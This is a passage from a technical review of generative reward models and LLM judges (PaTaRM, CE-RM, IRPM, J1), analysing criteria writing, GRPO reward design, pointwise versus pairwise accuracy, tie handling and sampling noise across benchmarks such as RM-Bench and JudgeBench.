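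The graded reward also encourages larger gaps after the order is correct, but only up to two points. If all four scores for a chosen answer beat the rejected average and one of them does so by more than two points, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, and GRPO reinforces the last score. With a fixed reward, all four rewards would be equal and the judge would learn nothing from the group. A limited target gap is compatible with all three sets of results, since Song and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also use a fixed margin for at least some pairs.

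### Writing the criteria first

In PaTaRM, Jian and colleagues supply basic scoring criteria for each type of task, such as correctness and logic for code, and the judge adds one to three of its own after reading the prompt and the answer. In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge scores a detailed answer about soaking it in vinegar on usefulness, simplicity and safety, for a total of 8.3. It gives a short answer about scrubbing with a brush 4.8, with comprehensiveness replacing safety as a criterion.

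Hu and colleagues consider this unfair to the answers, because scores based on different criteria are hard to compare. In CE-RM, the judge writes the criteria from the prompt alone and then uses the same list for every answer. It may still adjust a score for something the list doesn't cover. They tested the idea first by prompting Qwen3-Max, without any training, in three ways:

| Method | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
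|---|---|---|---|
| Score directly | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Write criteria after seeing the answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Write criteria from the prompt alone | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Shared criteria beat separate ones by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on three benchmarks with increasing numbers of answers per prompt. Hu and colleagues see this as a trend, which is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject. For images, Bai and colleagues instead let the criteria depend on the output, since a picture may have a defect that nobody would have thought to list in advance.

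#### Rewarding criteria and scores separately

For each preference pair, CE-RM's judge writes four lists of criteria. It then scores both answers twice under each list, which makes 4 lists and 16 evaluations. Each evaluation's reward is its win rate against the other answer's evaluations under the same list. Each list's reward is the overall win rate of the chosen answer:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n_e^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\sum_{k=1}^{n_e}\mathbb{1}[s_j^c > s_k^r],$$

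where $n_e$ is the number of evaluations of each answer under that list. If the eight scores in the worked example all came from one list, the chosen answer would win 10 of the 16 comparisons, and the list would earn 0.625. If a second list led to 14 wins, it would earn 0.875, and training would favor the second list over the first. GRPO normalises the criteria, the chosen answer's evaluations and the rejected answer's evaluations as three separate groups.

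A judge may assess an answer badly because it overlooked a mistake or because it used the wrong criteria. Separate rewards for the criteria and the scoring let training distinguish these two causes, which the other methods don't do. They do so only roughly, because careless scoring can also lower the reward for the criteria.

Hu and colleagues varied the numbers of lists and evaluations and measured average accuracy over five benchmarks:

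| Lists of criteria | Evaluations per answer and list | Total outputs per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4 |

They conclude that optimising the criteria matters more than adding evaluations, provided there are enough evaluations to give a stable reward. In support of this, four lists with two evaluations scored 3.0 points higher than two lists with four. However, with four lists, going from one evaluation to two added 3.8 points, so the number of evaluations also matters.

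Another of their tests suggests that better criteria account for only a small part of the final accuracy. They measured average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench at several stages. The original Qwen3-4B model scored 72.8%, and imitating a stronger model raised this to 76.5%. When the fully trained judge used criteria from that earlier stage, it scored 80.0%, and with its own criteria it scored 81.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 4.6 points, of which only 1.1 depended on using the improved criteria. (Practice with better criteria during training may also have improved the scoring, and this test can't separate that effect.)

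Training also reduced the variance of the judge's scores over four samples, each with new criteria, from 1.42 to 0.44. Hu and colleagues limited the judge to half-point steps because, in their early tests, steps of 0.1 often produced scores without a clear basis in the evaluation. J1 and IRPM allow decimals such as 7.3.

#### Learning from another model's scores

PaTaRM and CE-RM do not learn to score from preference pairs alone. Before reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on Qwen2.5-72B's assessments of the answers in about 17,800 pairs. They kept only pairs in which Qwen2.5-72B scored the chosen answer more than two points higher than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then used about 20,900 other pairs.

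Hu and colleagues began with about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max and filtered them. Qwen3-Max wrote three lists of criteria for each prompt and scored each answer three times under each list. The researchers kept a pair only if, under every list, each score for the chosen answer was higher than each score for the rejected answer. They then chose the list whose scores varied least and took the evaluation with the middle score. They also selected examples so that high and low scores were about equally common. For reinforcement learning, they required only one of the three lists to rank the answers correctly every time, which left about 5,700 pairs.

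Neither project needed human ratings, but both judges got their scoring scale from a larger model. J1 and IRPM apply reinforcement learning directly to an existing model, so they are better evidence that preference pairs are enough to train a scoring judge. But their prompts still supply part of the scale. IRPM's prompt describes five scoring bands, from "critical failure" (0 to 1) to "excellent" (8 to 10).

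### Which parts of IRPM mattered

Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of over 40,000 human preferences, each with a strength from 0 to 3. They dropped pairs with strength 0 or 1 and pairs with very long inputs, leaving about 21,000. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge when they changed one part of the method at a time. The exception is the version with weak preferences, which also has no margin.

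| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.1 | 62.0 | 67.6 |
| Full method, 4 samples per answer | 77.9 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 samples per answer | 76.7 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| 8 samples per answer | 77.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Score without a written critique | 76.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| No margin for strong preferences | 77.5 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| No margin, weak preferences included | 75.3 | 66.0 | 70.7 |

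Dropping weak preferences improved the average by 2.2 points, even though it removed much of the data. Song and colleagues suspect that weak preferences are noisier. That would explain the gain, because the methods in this section treat each label as certain and push the two scores apart even when annotators barely preferred one answer. The larger margin for strong preferences added another 1.1 points.

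Going from two samples per answer to four added 2.4 points, but eight samples brought no further gain. With only two, a single odd score can change the average a lot. Temperature, which controls how much the samples vary, had a moderate effect. Average accuracy was 72.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 74.0% at 1.0 and 73.1% at 1.5. At low temperatures the samples are nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

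Benchmark results fell by 2.4 points when the judge was asked for a score without a critique. To check that the critiques matched the scores, the researchers had GPT-5 guess the score from the critique alone for 2,000 examples, and the guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.89. In two other checks, they asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 whether 1,000 critiques were factually correct and whether they were relevant to the score. The models approved 95.9% and 86.0%, respectively. A critique could match its score and still be wrong about the answer, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence that writing critiques helps.

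Small differences in the table may be due to chance. One point on JudgeBench is only three or four pairs, and two training runs of the same method can give different results. One of J1's ablations gives a rough idea of how much. Whitehouse and colleagues gave their pairwise judge a negative reward for wrong verdicts instead of the standard 0. GRPO's normalisation should make the two schemes equivalent unless they handle invalid outputs differently, yet the judges differed by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 2.9 points on JudgeBench, in opposite directions. By that standard, the benefit of the adaptive margin is uncertain, but the total gain of 6.4 points over the untrained model is probably real.

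### Scalar models trained on the same pairs

Generative judges take more compute to train and run than scalar models, so developers will want to know how much the written reasoning helps. Jian and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from the same Qwen3 base models and on the same preference pairs as PaTaRM. RM-Bench divides its comparisons into three difficulty levels. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the hard ones.

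| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 62.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted only | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 70.7 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

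The scalar models were 2.0 and 2.7 points better on RewardBench, but PaTaRM was 8.4 and 9.4 points better on RM-Bench. Nearly all of PaTaRM's lead on RM-Bench comes from the medium and hard comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, the scalar model scored 28 points lower on the hard level than on the easy level, while PaTaRM scored 8 points lower. The scalar models seem to have learned partly to reward an elaborate style, which helps when the good answers have one.

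Jian and colleagues describe the scalar models' results on RM-Bench as negative transfer because they scored below the untrained base models. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the base models wrote an explanation before each score and the scalar models couldn't. The drop may come more from losing this reasoning step than from the training data. The comparison with PaTaRM is also somewhat uneven, even though the models trained on identical pairs, because PaTaRM also learned from the 72-billion-parameter model's written assessments.

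IRPM avoids that second problem because it used no assessments from another model. Trained on the same 21,000 pairs and base model, Qwen3-32B, IRPM-Mean scored 79.6% on RM-Bench and 74.6% on JudgeBench, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 74.3% and 68.9%. With prompting alone, the base model had scored 76.8% and 68.9%, so nearly half of IRPM's lead over the Bradley–Terry model on RM-Bench existed before any training, while all of its lead on JudgeBench came from training.

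#### J1's comparison and its swapped columns

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar model on J1's pairs, starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B. Their table of results appears to have two column headings in the wrong order. It lists 73.4 for J1 under JudgeBench, but everywhere else in the paper 73.4 is J1's score on RM-Bench. With the two headings exchanged, the results are:

| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
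|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 57.5 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 51.1 | 67.8 |
| J1, 8B | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 68.8 |

FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge can check detailed instructions. The paper reports that J1's largest gain was on RM-Bench, which it calls the hardest benchmark. If the correction is right, that 7.4-point gain was on JudgeBench, and the scalar model scored slightly higher than J1 on RM-Bench.

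The J1 judge in this comparison has the same scores on PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench as the pairwise judge elsewhere in the paper, so it is also the pairwise one. The table therefore can't show whether written reasoning helps a judge that sees only one answer. On JudgeBench, the pointwise J1 judge of the same size scored 57.7%, with ties counted as errors, and the scalar model scored 51.1%. This suggests that written reasoning does help a pointwise judge, at least on difficult reasoning problems.

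PaTaRM and IRPM clearly outperformed scalar models on RM-Bench, but J1 had no advantage over them. The base models may explain the difference. Qwen3-8B scored 71% to 73% on RM-Bench before any training as a judge, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% even when it could compare both answers. A generative judge can use its base model's reasoning, so it gains more from a base model that reasons well.

#### Wrong labels

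Jian and colleagues also compared PaTaRM with a scalar model after randomly flipping some preference labels. With 10% to 20% of labels flipped, PaTaRM's best result on RewardBench was slightly higher than with clean labels, while the scalar model's best result fell steadily. They suggest that a little noise stops the judge from relying on superficial patterns. Since they compare the best point in each training run, the small improvement could also be luck.

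When half the labels were flipped at random, the scalar model fell to chance, but PaTaRM recovered after an initial drop. Such labels contain no information about which answer is better, so PaTaRM can't have learned to judge from them. It must have kept the ability it already had from its base model and the 72-billion-parameter model's assessments, as Jian and colleagues partly acknowledge. The scalar model had a new output layer and no such prior ability. But a pairwise generative judge also collapsed under the same conditions, so averaging several scores may have helped PaTaRM resist the noise.

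#### The cost of training

Song and colleagues needed 21 hours to train a Bradley–Terry model from Qwen3-32B and 82 hours to train IRPM on the same hardware and data. Generating the sampled judgements is most of the work in training a judge like IRPM, so training time grows with the number of samples. Jian and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge in 4.4 hours with 4 samples, 8.8 hours with 8, and 17.3 hours with 16.

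## How much accuracy pointwise judges lose, and why

In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges from the same base models on the same 22,000 preference pairs, so comparing them is a good way to measure what a judge loses by seeing only one answer. On PPE Correctness, their 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge picks the right answer in 72.9% of pairs in one order and 72.3% in the other. It is right in both orders on 61.2% of pairs and changes its choice when the order is swapped on 21.9%. The pointwise judge of the same size scores the right answer higher in 65.0% of pairs and gives both answers the same score in 13.7%.

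Neither 61.2 nor 72.9 is a fair comparison for the pointwise judge's score of 65.0. Whitehouse and colleagues compare it with 61.2 and conclude that the pointwise judge is better, but a comparison with 72.9 would suggest that it is almost eight points worse.

### How ties count

Position-consistent accuracy favors pointwise judges because it tests a pairwise judge twice, once in each answer order, but a pointwise judge only once. A pairwise judge that guesses at random in each order is right both times on 25% of pairs, while a pointwise judge that scores answers at random, without ties, is right on 50%. Single-order accuracy instead favors pairwise judges. A pairwise judge that can't tell which answer is better still picks one and is right half the time, while a pointwise judge that gives both answers the same score gets no credit.

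A developer who needs a winner can break ties with a coin toss, which will be right half the time. This adds half the tie rate to the pointwise judge's accuracy, raising it from 65.0 to 71.9. The comparable figure for the pairwise judge is 72.6, its average accuracy over the two orders, which is the accuracy of running it once in a random order. The gap is then 0.7 points.

The table shows the same calculation for all of J1's Llama judges, in percent. The first two columns of figures are published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

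| Benchmark and judge | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pointwise: ties count as errors | Pairwise: average of both orders | Pointwise: ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, untrained 8B | 30.2 | 42.9 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| PPE Correctness, J1 8B | 39.1 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE Correctness, J1 70B | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench, untrained 8B | 32.3 | 46.3 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
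| JudgeBench, J1 8B | 42.0 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench, J1 70B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

(The 8B pairwise judge here is the version trained on both orders without the joint reward. The joint reward raises the first column to 43.9 and 45.4 but changes the averages by little more than a point.)

Whitehouse and colleagues later added judges based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On PPE Correctness, the pointwise judge scores 75.8 when ties get half credit, while the pairwise judge averages 74.4. A multitask version, trained to judge in both formats, scores 75.9 pointwise and 76.5 pairwise by the same measures.

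After training, the pointwise judges are between 0.7 points worse and 1.4 points better than the pairwise judges on PPE Correctness. With about 12,700 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is roughly 0.4 points, and repeating the training would add more variation. These results show no clear loss of accuracy from scoring answers separately. The differences on JudgeBench are larger, favouring the pointwise judge at 8B and the pairwise judge at 70B, but they are also weak evidence because JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and a standard error of about 2.5 points.

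A developer filtering training data may prefer to discard undecided pairs instead of choosing a winner at random. On PPE Correctness, the 70B pairwise judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 78% of pairs, and about 78% of those verdicts are right. The pointwise judge gives different scores on 86% of pairs and is right on about 75% of those. Both methods take two runs per pair, but the pairwise judge keeps slightly fewer pairs and labels them slightly more accurately.

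### Agreement with human preferences

The loss is clearer when the labels record which answer people preferred rather than which was correct. PPE Preference, the second part of PPE, contains 10,200 human choices between chat answers. J1's 70B pairwise judge matches 66.3% of them and the pointwise judge 50.6%, counting ties as errors. At 8B, the figures are 60.3% and 54.9%.

The larger pointwise judge does worse than the smaller one, probably because it ties more often (13.7% against 9.4% on PPE Correctness). When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer, which makes exact ties rare, agreement rose to 65.1% at 70B and 60.1% at 8B. With a majority vote over 32 verdicts, the pairwise judges reached 67.0% and 60.6%, which is 1.9 and 0.5 points higher.

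Off-the-shelf models show a similar gap. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MT-Bench pairs on which all human annotators agreed, giving half credit for ties. Its best accuracy was 83.6% pointwise and 87.3% pairwise. Perhaps people choose between two decent answers based on small differences in tone or detail that a judge would notice when comparing them but not mention when it sees either answer alone.

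### Thirty-two scores against thirty-two votes

On PPE Correctness, averaging 32 scores raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge's accuracy from 72.9% to only 73.7%. At 8B, the pairwise judge stayed ahead, 61.9% to 60.7%.

Averaging raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy by 9.8 points, but coin tosses would have produced 6.9 of those points. The other 2.9 come from information in the average that a single score leaves out.

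But the published results by subject don't quite fit the 74.8. PPE Correctness draws its questions from five older tests, and the overall score is normally close to their plain average, which here would be 77.8. The odd figure is 81.9% on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, where the same judge scored 60.7% without averaging. A score of about 67% would match the published total, so 81.9 may be a misprint. The pointwise judge is ahead of the pairwise one with either figure, and on the other four tests it is between 0.5 points behind and 3.6 points ahead.

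The pointwise judge also used more compute. At 32 samples per pair, it generates 64 outputs, because it judges each answer separately, while the pairwise judge generates 32. Pointwise outputs were shorter than pairwise ones in the 8B training runs. If the same ratio held here, the pointwise judge would still generate 20% to 60% more text per pair. It also processes the question twice as many times.

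Whitehouse and colleagues measured PPE accuracy with the answers in a single random order. A bias toward one position would therefore affect every vote in the same direction, and more votes in that order would not remove it. A fairer test would give the pairwise judge another 32 votes with the answers swapped.

As the number of answers per prompt increases, pointwise runs grow more slowly than pairwise runs because each answer's average score can be reused in every comparison. With three answers, taking 32 samples per answer or per pair requires 96 runs in either format. With four, it requires 128 pointwise runs or 192 pairwise runs.

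### The same test with IRPM

Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison with human preference labels. They trained a pairwise judge and a pointwise judge, IRPM-Mean, from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. The pairwise judge scored higher on RM-Bench (84.3% against 79.6%), but the pointwise judge scored higher on JudgeBench (74.6% against 71.1%). Averaged over the two benchmarks, their scores were almost the same, at 77.7% for the pairwise judge and 77.1% for the pointwise judge.

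Song and colleagues give half credit for ties. IRPM-Mean, the pointwise judge, tied on 5.1% of RM-Bench comparisons and 9.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Counting ties as errors would lower its scores to about 77.1% and 70.1%, and its 3.5-point lead on JudgeBench would become a one-point deficit. The original lead is only about 12 pairs.

They also matched the number of judgements sampled per pair during training, using the smaller Qwen3-8B. The figures are averages over RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

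| Judgements per training pair | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| 16 | 75.1 | 73.7 |

The pairwise judge was more accurate each time, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. A pointwise judge has to split its samples between the two answers, which may explain why it lost the most accuracy with the smallest budget.

Song and colleagues averaged several scores per answer from the 32B pointwise judge at test time. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. Ties fell from 8.2% to 2.3% and then 0.47%. With eight scores, it reached 84.8% on RM-Bench, slightly above the pairwise judge's 84.3%. But that took 16 runs per pair, and the pairwise judge's result used no averaging, so this doesn't show that the pointwise judge is better with equal compute.

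### One benchmark, several scoring rules

Published JudgeBench scores are especially hard to compare because researchers use different scoring rules. Whitehouse and colleagues require a pairwise judge to pick the right response in both presentation orders, and they count a pointwise tie as an error. Song and colleagues give a pointwise tie half a point.

The scoring rule can change accuracy enough to reverse a result. Song and colleagues report that their 32B pointwise judge beats J1's multitask judge on JudgeBench, 74.6% to 71.4%. But their score includes half credit, while J1's pairwise score requires two correct verdicts per pair. Without the half credit, the pointwise judge would score about 70.1%. IRPM's Llama-8B judge and J1's pointwise judge of the same size both have a published score of 57.7%, but J1's would be 61.7% under IRPM's rule.

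Hu and colleagues' main results table lists J1's 8B judges at 42.0% for the pairwise version and 57.7% for the pointwise version. Most of this 15.7-point difference arises because the pairwise judge must be correct in both response orders to get credit. When its accuracy is averaged over the two orders and ties get half credit, the difference is 4.4 points. The table combines published figures like these with results from Hu and colleagues' own tests of other judges, so small differences between its rows are not good evidence for either format.

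Results on RewardBench and PPE are easier to compare across papers because Whitehouse and colleagues report accuracy there with each pair in one random order. However, papers still treat ties differently. IRPM's 32B judge ties on 5.0% of RewardBench pairs and 10.4% of PPE Correctness pairs, so half credit for ties adds 2.5 points to its accuracy on RewardBench and 5.2 points on PPE Correctness.

### The missing second answer

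If pointwise judges are less accurate, the most obvious explanation is that they have no other answer to check against. When two solutions to an arithmetic problem end in 105 and 103, at least one is wrong, and a pairwise judge can look for the step where they diverge. A pointwise judge may miss the error and give both solutions a 9.

The results of Wang and colleagues on RewardBench fit this explanation, but they also show a drawback. In the table, each model scored the two answers either separately or in one prompt. The pairwise scores are averages over both orders, so each method took two runs per pair. The models gave no explanation, and each score is the mean of the model's probability distribution over the nine possible scores.

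| Judge | Reasoning: pointwise | Reasoning: pairwise | Chat Hard: pointwise | Chat Hard: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 92.4 | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 87.6 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 | 80.2 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 77.6 | 75.1 | 54.4 | 43.0 |

Seeing both answers raised accuracy on reasoning problems for three of the four judges, by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but lowered it for all four on Chat Hard, the trickier chat questions, by 9 to 14 points. This supports the idea that comparison makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between two answers, including misleading ones. The output format also matters. When asked only which answer was better, GPT-4o scored 79.4% on Chat Hard, almost as high as its pointwise result.

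Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing a second answer. On RewardBench overall, GPT-4o did best with pairwise verdicts (90.5%, against at most 88.4% with pointwise scores), while the three smaller models did best with pointwise scores. J1's results don't show this pattern. With ties counted half, the gap between pairwise and pointwise accuracy on PPE Correctness is similar at 8B and 70B, and with 32 samples only the larger judge does better pointwise than pairwise. All the models Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which comparison starts to help may have changed.

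IRPM's pairwise judge led by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, possibly because the benchmark's right and wrong answers can differ by a single altered fact. When two answers are nearly identical, a pairwise judge can find the mistake by looking for what differs. In JudgeBench, each pair consists of separate attempts at a problem by the same model, so many of the differences between them are irrelevant to which is correct. This could explain why different formats do better on the two benchmarks, though nobody has tested it directly.

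#### Evidence from generated video

A test with images rules out most of the other explanations. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates videos of rare traffic situations, such as a car spinning on the spot. They needed a reward model to assess how realistic the vehicles looked.

The researchers made training pairs without human labels. Their video model works from rough images of the scene, and its vehicles look worse when it receives fewer of these images. They generated each scene with a rough image for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame, then cut out the same vehicle from the same frame of each version. This gave them three pictures whose order of quality was known. They also blurred or distorted many of the pictures, always more strongly for the worse one in a pair, and sharpened some of the worse ones so that a judge couldn't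 rely on sharpness alone.

Both judges used the same frozen image network, DINOv3, with a small trained network on top. The pointwise version turned one picture into a score. The pairwise version took the features of both pictures, ran them through its top layers in each order, and combined the two outputs $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$ as

$$P(I_1 \succ I_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{12}-s_{21}}{2}\right).$$

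Swapping the pictures only changes the sign inside the brackets, so this pairwise judge always prefers the same picture in either order. It was right on 95% of the test pairs, compared with 91% for the pointwise judge.

Neither judge writes criteria, samples its score or rounds it to a fixed scale, so these steps can't explain the four-point gap. A plausible cause is that the pointwise judge sees only one picture. Both pictures in a pair show the same vehicle from the same angle in the same light. A pairwise judge can ignore these shared features and look for distortion, but a pointwise judge needs information about how that particular vehicle should look.

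Besides seeing only one picture at a time, the pointwise judge was handicapped by its limited score range. Zhang and colleagues restricted its scores to between 0 and 1 and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 1, which caps the predicted probability of a preference at σ(1) ≈ 73%, even when one picture is obviously worse. The loss on a pair can't fall below 0.31, and its slope with respect to the score difference is always at least 0.27 in magnitude. Training therefore keeps pushing apart scores that are already in the right order, which may leave too little room on the scale for finer distinctions. A judge with unlimited scores would have been a better baseline, and the gap might then have been smaller than four points.

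#### A reference answer from the judge

J1's pointwise judge sees only one answer, but it can write a reference answer to compare it with. If the judge can solve the problem, its solution can expose an error as well as a second answer could. If it makes the same mistake as the answer it is judging, the reference will contain it too, and the wrong answer will look correct. A pairwise judge that sees two independent answers can at least tell that something is wrong when they disagree.

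Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a pointwise judge without this instruction, so it isn't clear how much the reference answer helps. They tried two prompts for the pairwise judge, one of which asked it to plan the evaluation first, and the scores on PPE Correctness were similar (59.2% and 58.9%). But both prompts suggested a reference answer where helpful, so comparing them doesn't show its effect either.

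### Coarse scores

Ties are not simply a result of having too few scores to choose from. J1's scale has 101 values, and if the judge spread its scores evenly over all of them, two unrelated answers would tie about 1% of the time. A tie rate of 13.7% is what one would expect from an even spread over only seven values. (Answers to the same question are often similar in quality, so the judge probably uses more than seven.)

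Wang and colleagues tested whether a finer scale helps. When GPT-4o gave its most likely score without an explanation, its scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs with a nine-point scale and 20% with a 99-point scale, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the finer scale reduced ties from 35% to 24%, but accuracy stayed about the same. A model with 99 options may keep using a few familiar numbers, such as 80 and 85.

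A better remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so A wins. This method needs no extra runs, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities.

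On RewardBench, using the mean score instead of the most likely score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs where the most likely scores tied, which made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On these pairs, the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Breaking ties with the mean should therefore add 17% × 0.22 ≈ 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 35% × 0.19 ≈ 6.7 points for Llama, close to the observed gains of 4.0 and 7.1. The judges' score distributions contained information about which answer was better, and keeping only the most likely score discarded it.

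Across all the formats and models tested, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score helped slightly more, bringing GPT-4o to 88.4% and Llama to 79.9%. A small chance of a very low score may mean that the judge has partly detected a serious fault.

#### When the judge explains its score

The mean is less useful when the model writes an explanation before scoring. If it concludes in the explanation that an answer is good but incomplete, it may be almost certain to write a 7, and the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. With a short explanation, the mean improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 85.1% to 87.4%. Llama's accuracy using the mean was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

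Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that pointwise judges give their score without an explanation. But Song and colleagues' trained judge, IRPM, did 2.4 points better when it wrote a critique. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues used only one brief explanation per answer, from untrained models, while IRPM learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that lead to good scores.

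A judge that reasons can recover some of the lost information by reasoning several times and averaging the scores. One run may give an answer a 7 and another an 8, and the average will lie between them. J1 averages 32 scores in this way, and IRPM averages eight. Averaging achieves much the same as reading the probabilities but takes many more runs.

#### Pairwise judges lose information too

A pairwise judge also discards information when it reports only a winner. If it picks a different response when their order is swapped, averaging each response's probability of winning over both orders can still produce a winner.

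Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining Llama-3.1-8B's judgments from the two answer orders, with the model explaining its choice and allowed to declare a tie. Combining the final verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities and then picking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. J1's 70B pairwise judge changes its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers are swapped, and using the strength of its preference in each order might resolve many of those cases correctly. The comparison at the start of this section doesn't use preference strength, and it likewise uses only one score per answer from the pointwise judge.

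### Shifting criteria and noisy scores

Sampling noise matters most when two answers have close scores, and scoring the answers separately seems to bring their scores closer. Whitehouse and colleagues compared their 8B pointwise judge with a pairwise judge that scores both answers together. The pairwise judge used fewer distinct scores but left larger gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers. They attribute this to the pairwise judge's ability to contrast the two answers directly.

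IRPM's results show that noise causes wrong orderings as well as ties. On RM-Bench, averaging eight scores reduced ties from 5.1% to 0.28% and raised accuracy by 5.2 points, from 79.6% to 84.8%. A tie already counted as half correct, so resolving the removed ties could have added at most 2.4 points. More than half of the gain must therefore have come from pairs that a single score put in the wrong order.

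Averaging helped much less with human preferences. On PPE Preference, ties fell from 11.3% to 0.89%, but accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. Even if the whole gain came from broken ties, averaging would have picked the preferred answer in only about two-thirds of those ties. Some of them were probably between answers of about equal quality, where people's choices are hard to predict.

Part of the noise comes from criteria that change from one evaluation to the next. To measure this, Hu and colleagues sampled four scores for each answer, either all under one list of criteria or each under a different list, and averaged the variance over three benchmarks.

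| Judge | Variance, same criteria | Variance, new criteria each time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.62 | 1.42 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| CE-RM after reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0.44 |

Changing the criteria more than doubled the variance both before and after full training. If both answers are scored against the same list of criteria, some of this extra variance cancels out, because a strict list lowers both scores.

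As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose one answer deserves half a point more than the other and the scores are normally distributed. With CE-RM's variance of 0.44 for each score, the better answer would score higher about 70% of the time. If both answers share a list, and a change of list would shift both scores equally, only the variance of 0.18 affects the comparison and the figure rises to 80%. Averaging four scores for each answer under that list would raise it to 95%.

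Real lists of criteria don't shift both answers' scores equally. In the test with Qwen3-Max, using the same criteria for both answers improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.5 points over writing them separately for each. Shifting criteria therefore cause some error, but less than ties or sampling noise do. Shared criteria also take little compute, since the judge writes them only once per prompt.

CE-RM still benefits from averaging several scores per answer. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% with one score to 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four. With four, it gained 5.3 points on PPE Correctness, 3.4 on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench, but only 1.7 on RewardBench 2 and 1.0 on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues note that the three benchmarks with the largest gains have no special rule for ties, and CE-RM's half-point scale makes ties common. IRPM also gained a lot on RM-Bench,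 even though its evaluation gave half credit for ties, so noise probably contributed to CE-RM's gains as well.

### Training one judge in both formats

If a pointwise judge loses accuracy because it never sees two answers together, training it to compare answers might help it learn which differences matter. J1's multitask judge tests this idea because it is a single model trained both to compare answers and to score each one separately.

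Training on both tasks mainly improved comparisons. On PPE Correctness, the 32-billion-parameter judge trained only on comparisons averaged 74.4% over the two orders, while the multitask judge averaged 76.5%. Learning to score answers separately may have taught the judge to examine each answer before comparing them. In pointwise scoring, with half credit for ties, the judge trained only on that task reached 75.8% and the multitask judge 75.9%, so learning to compare seems to have added almost nothing there.

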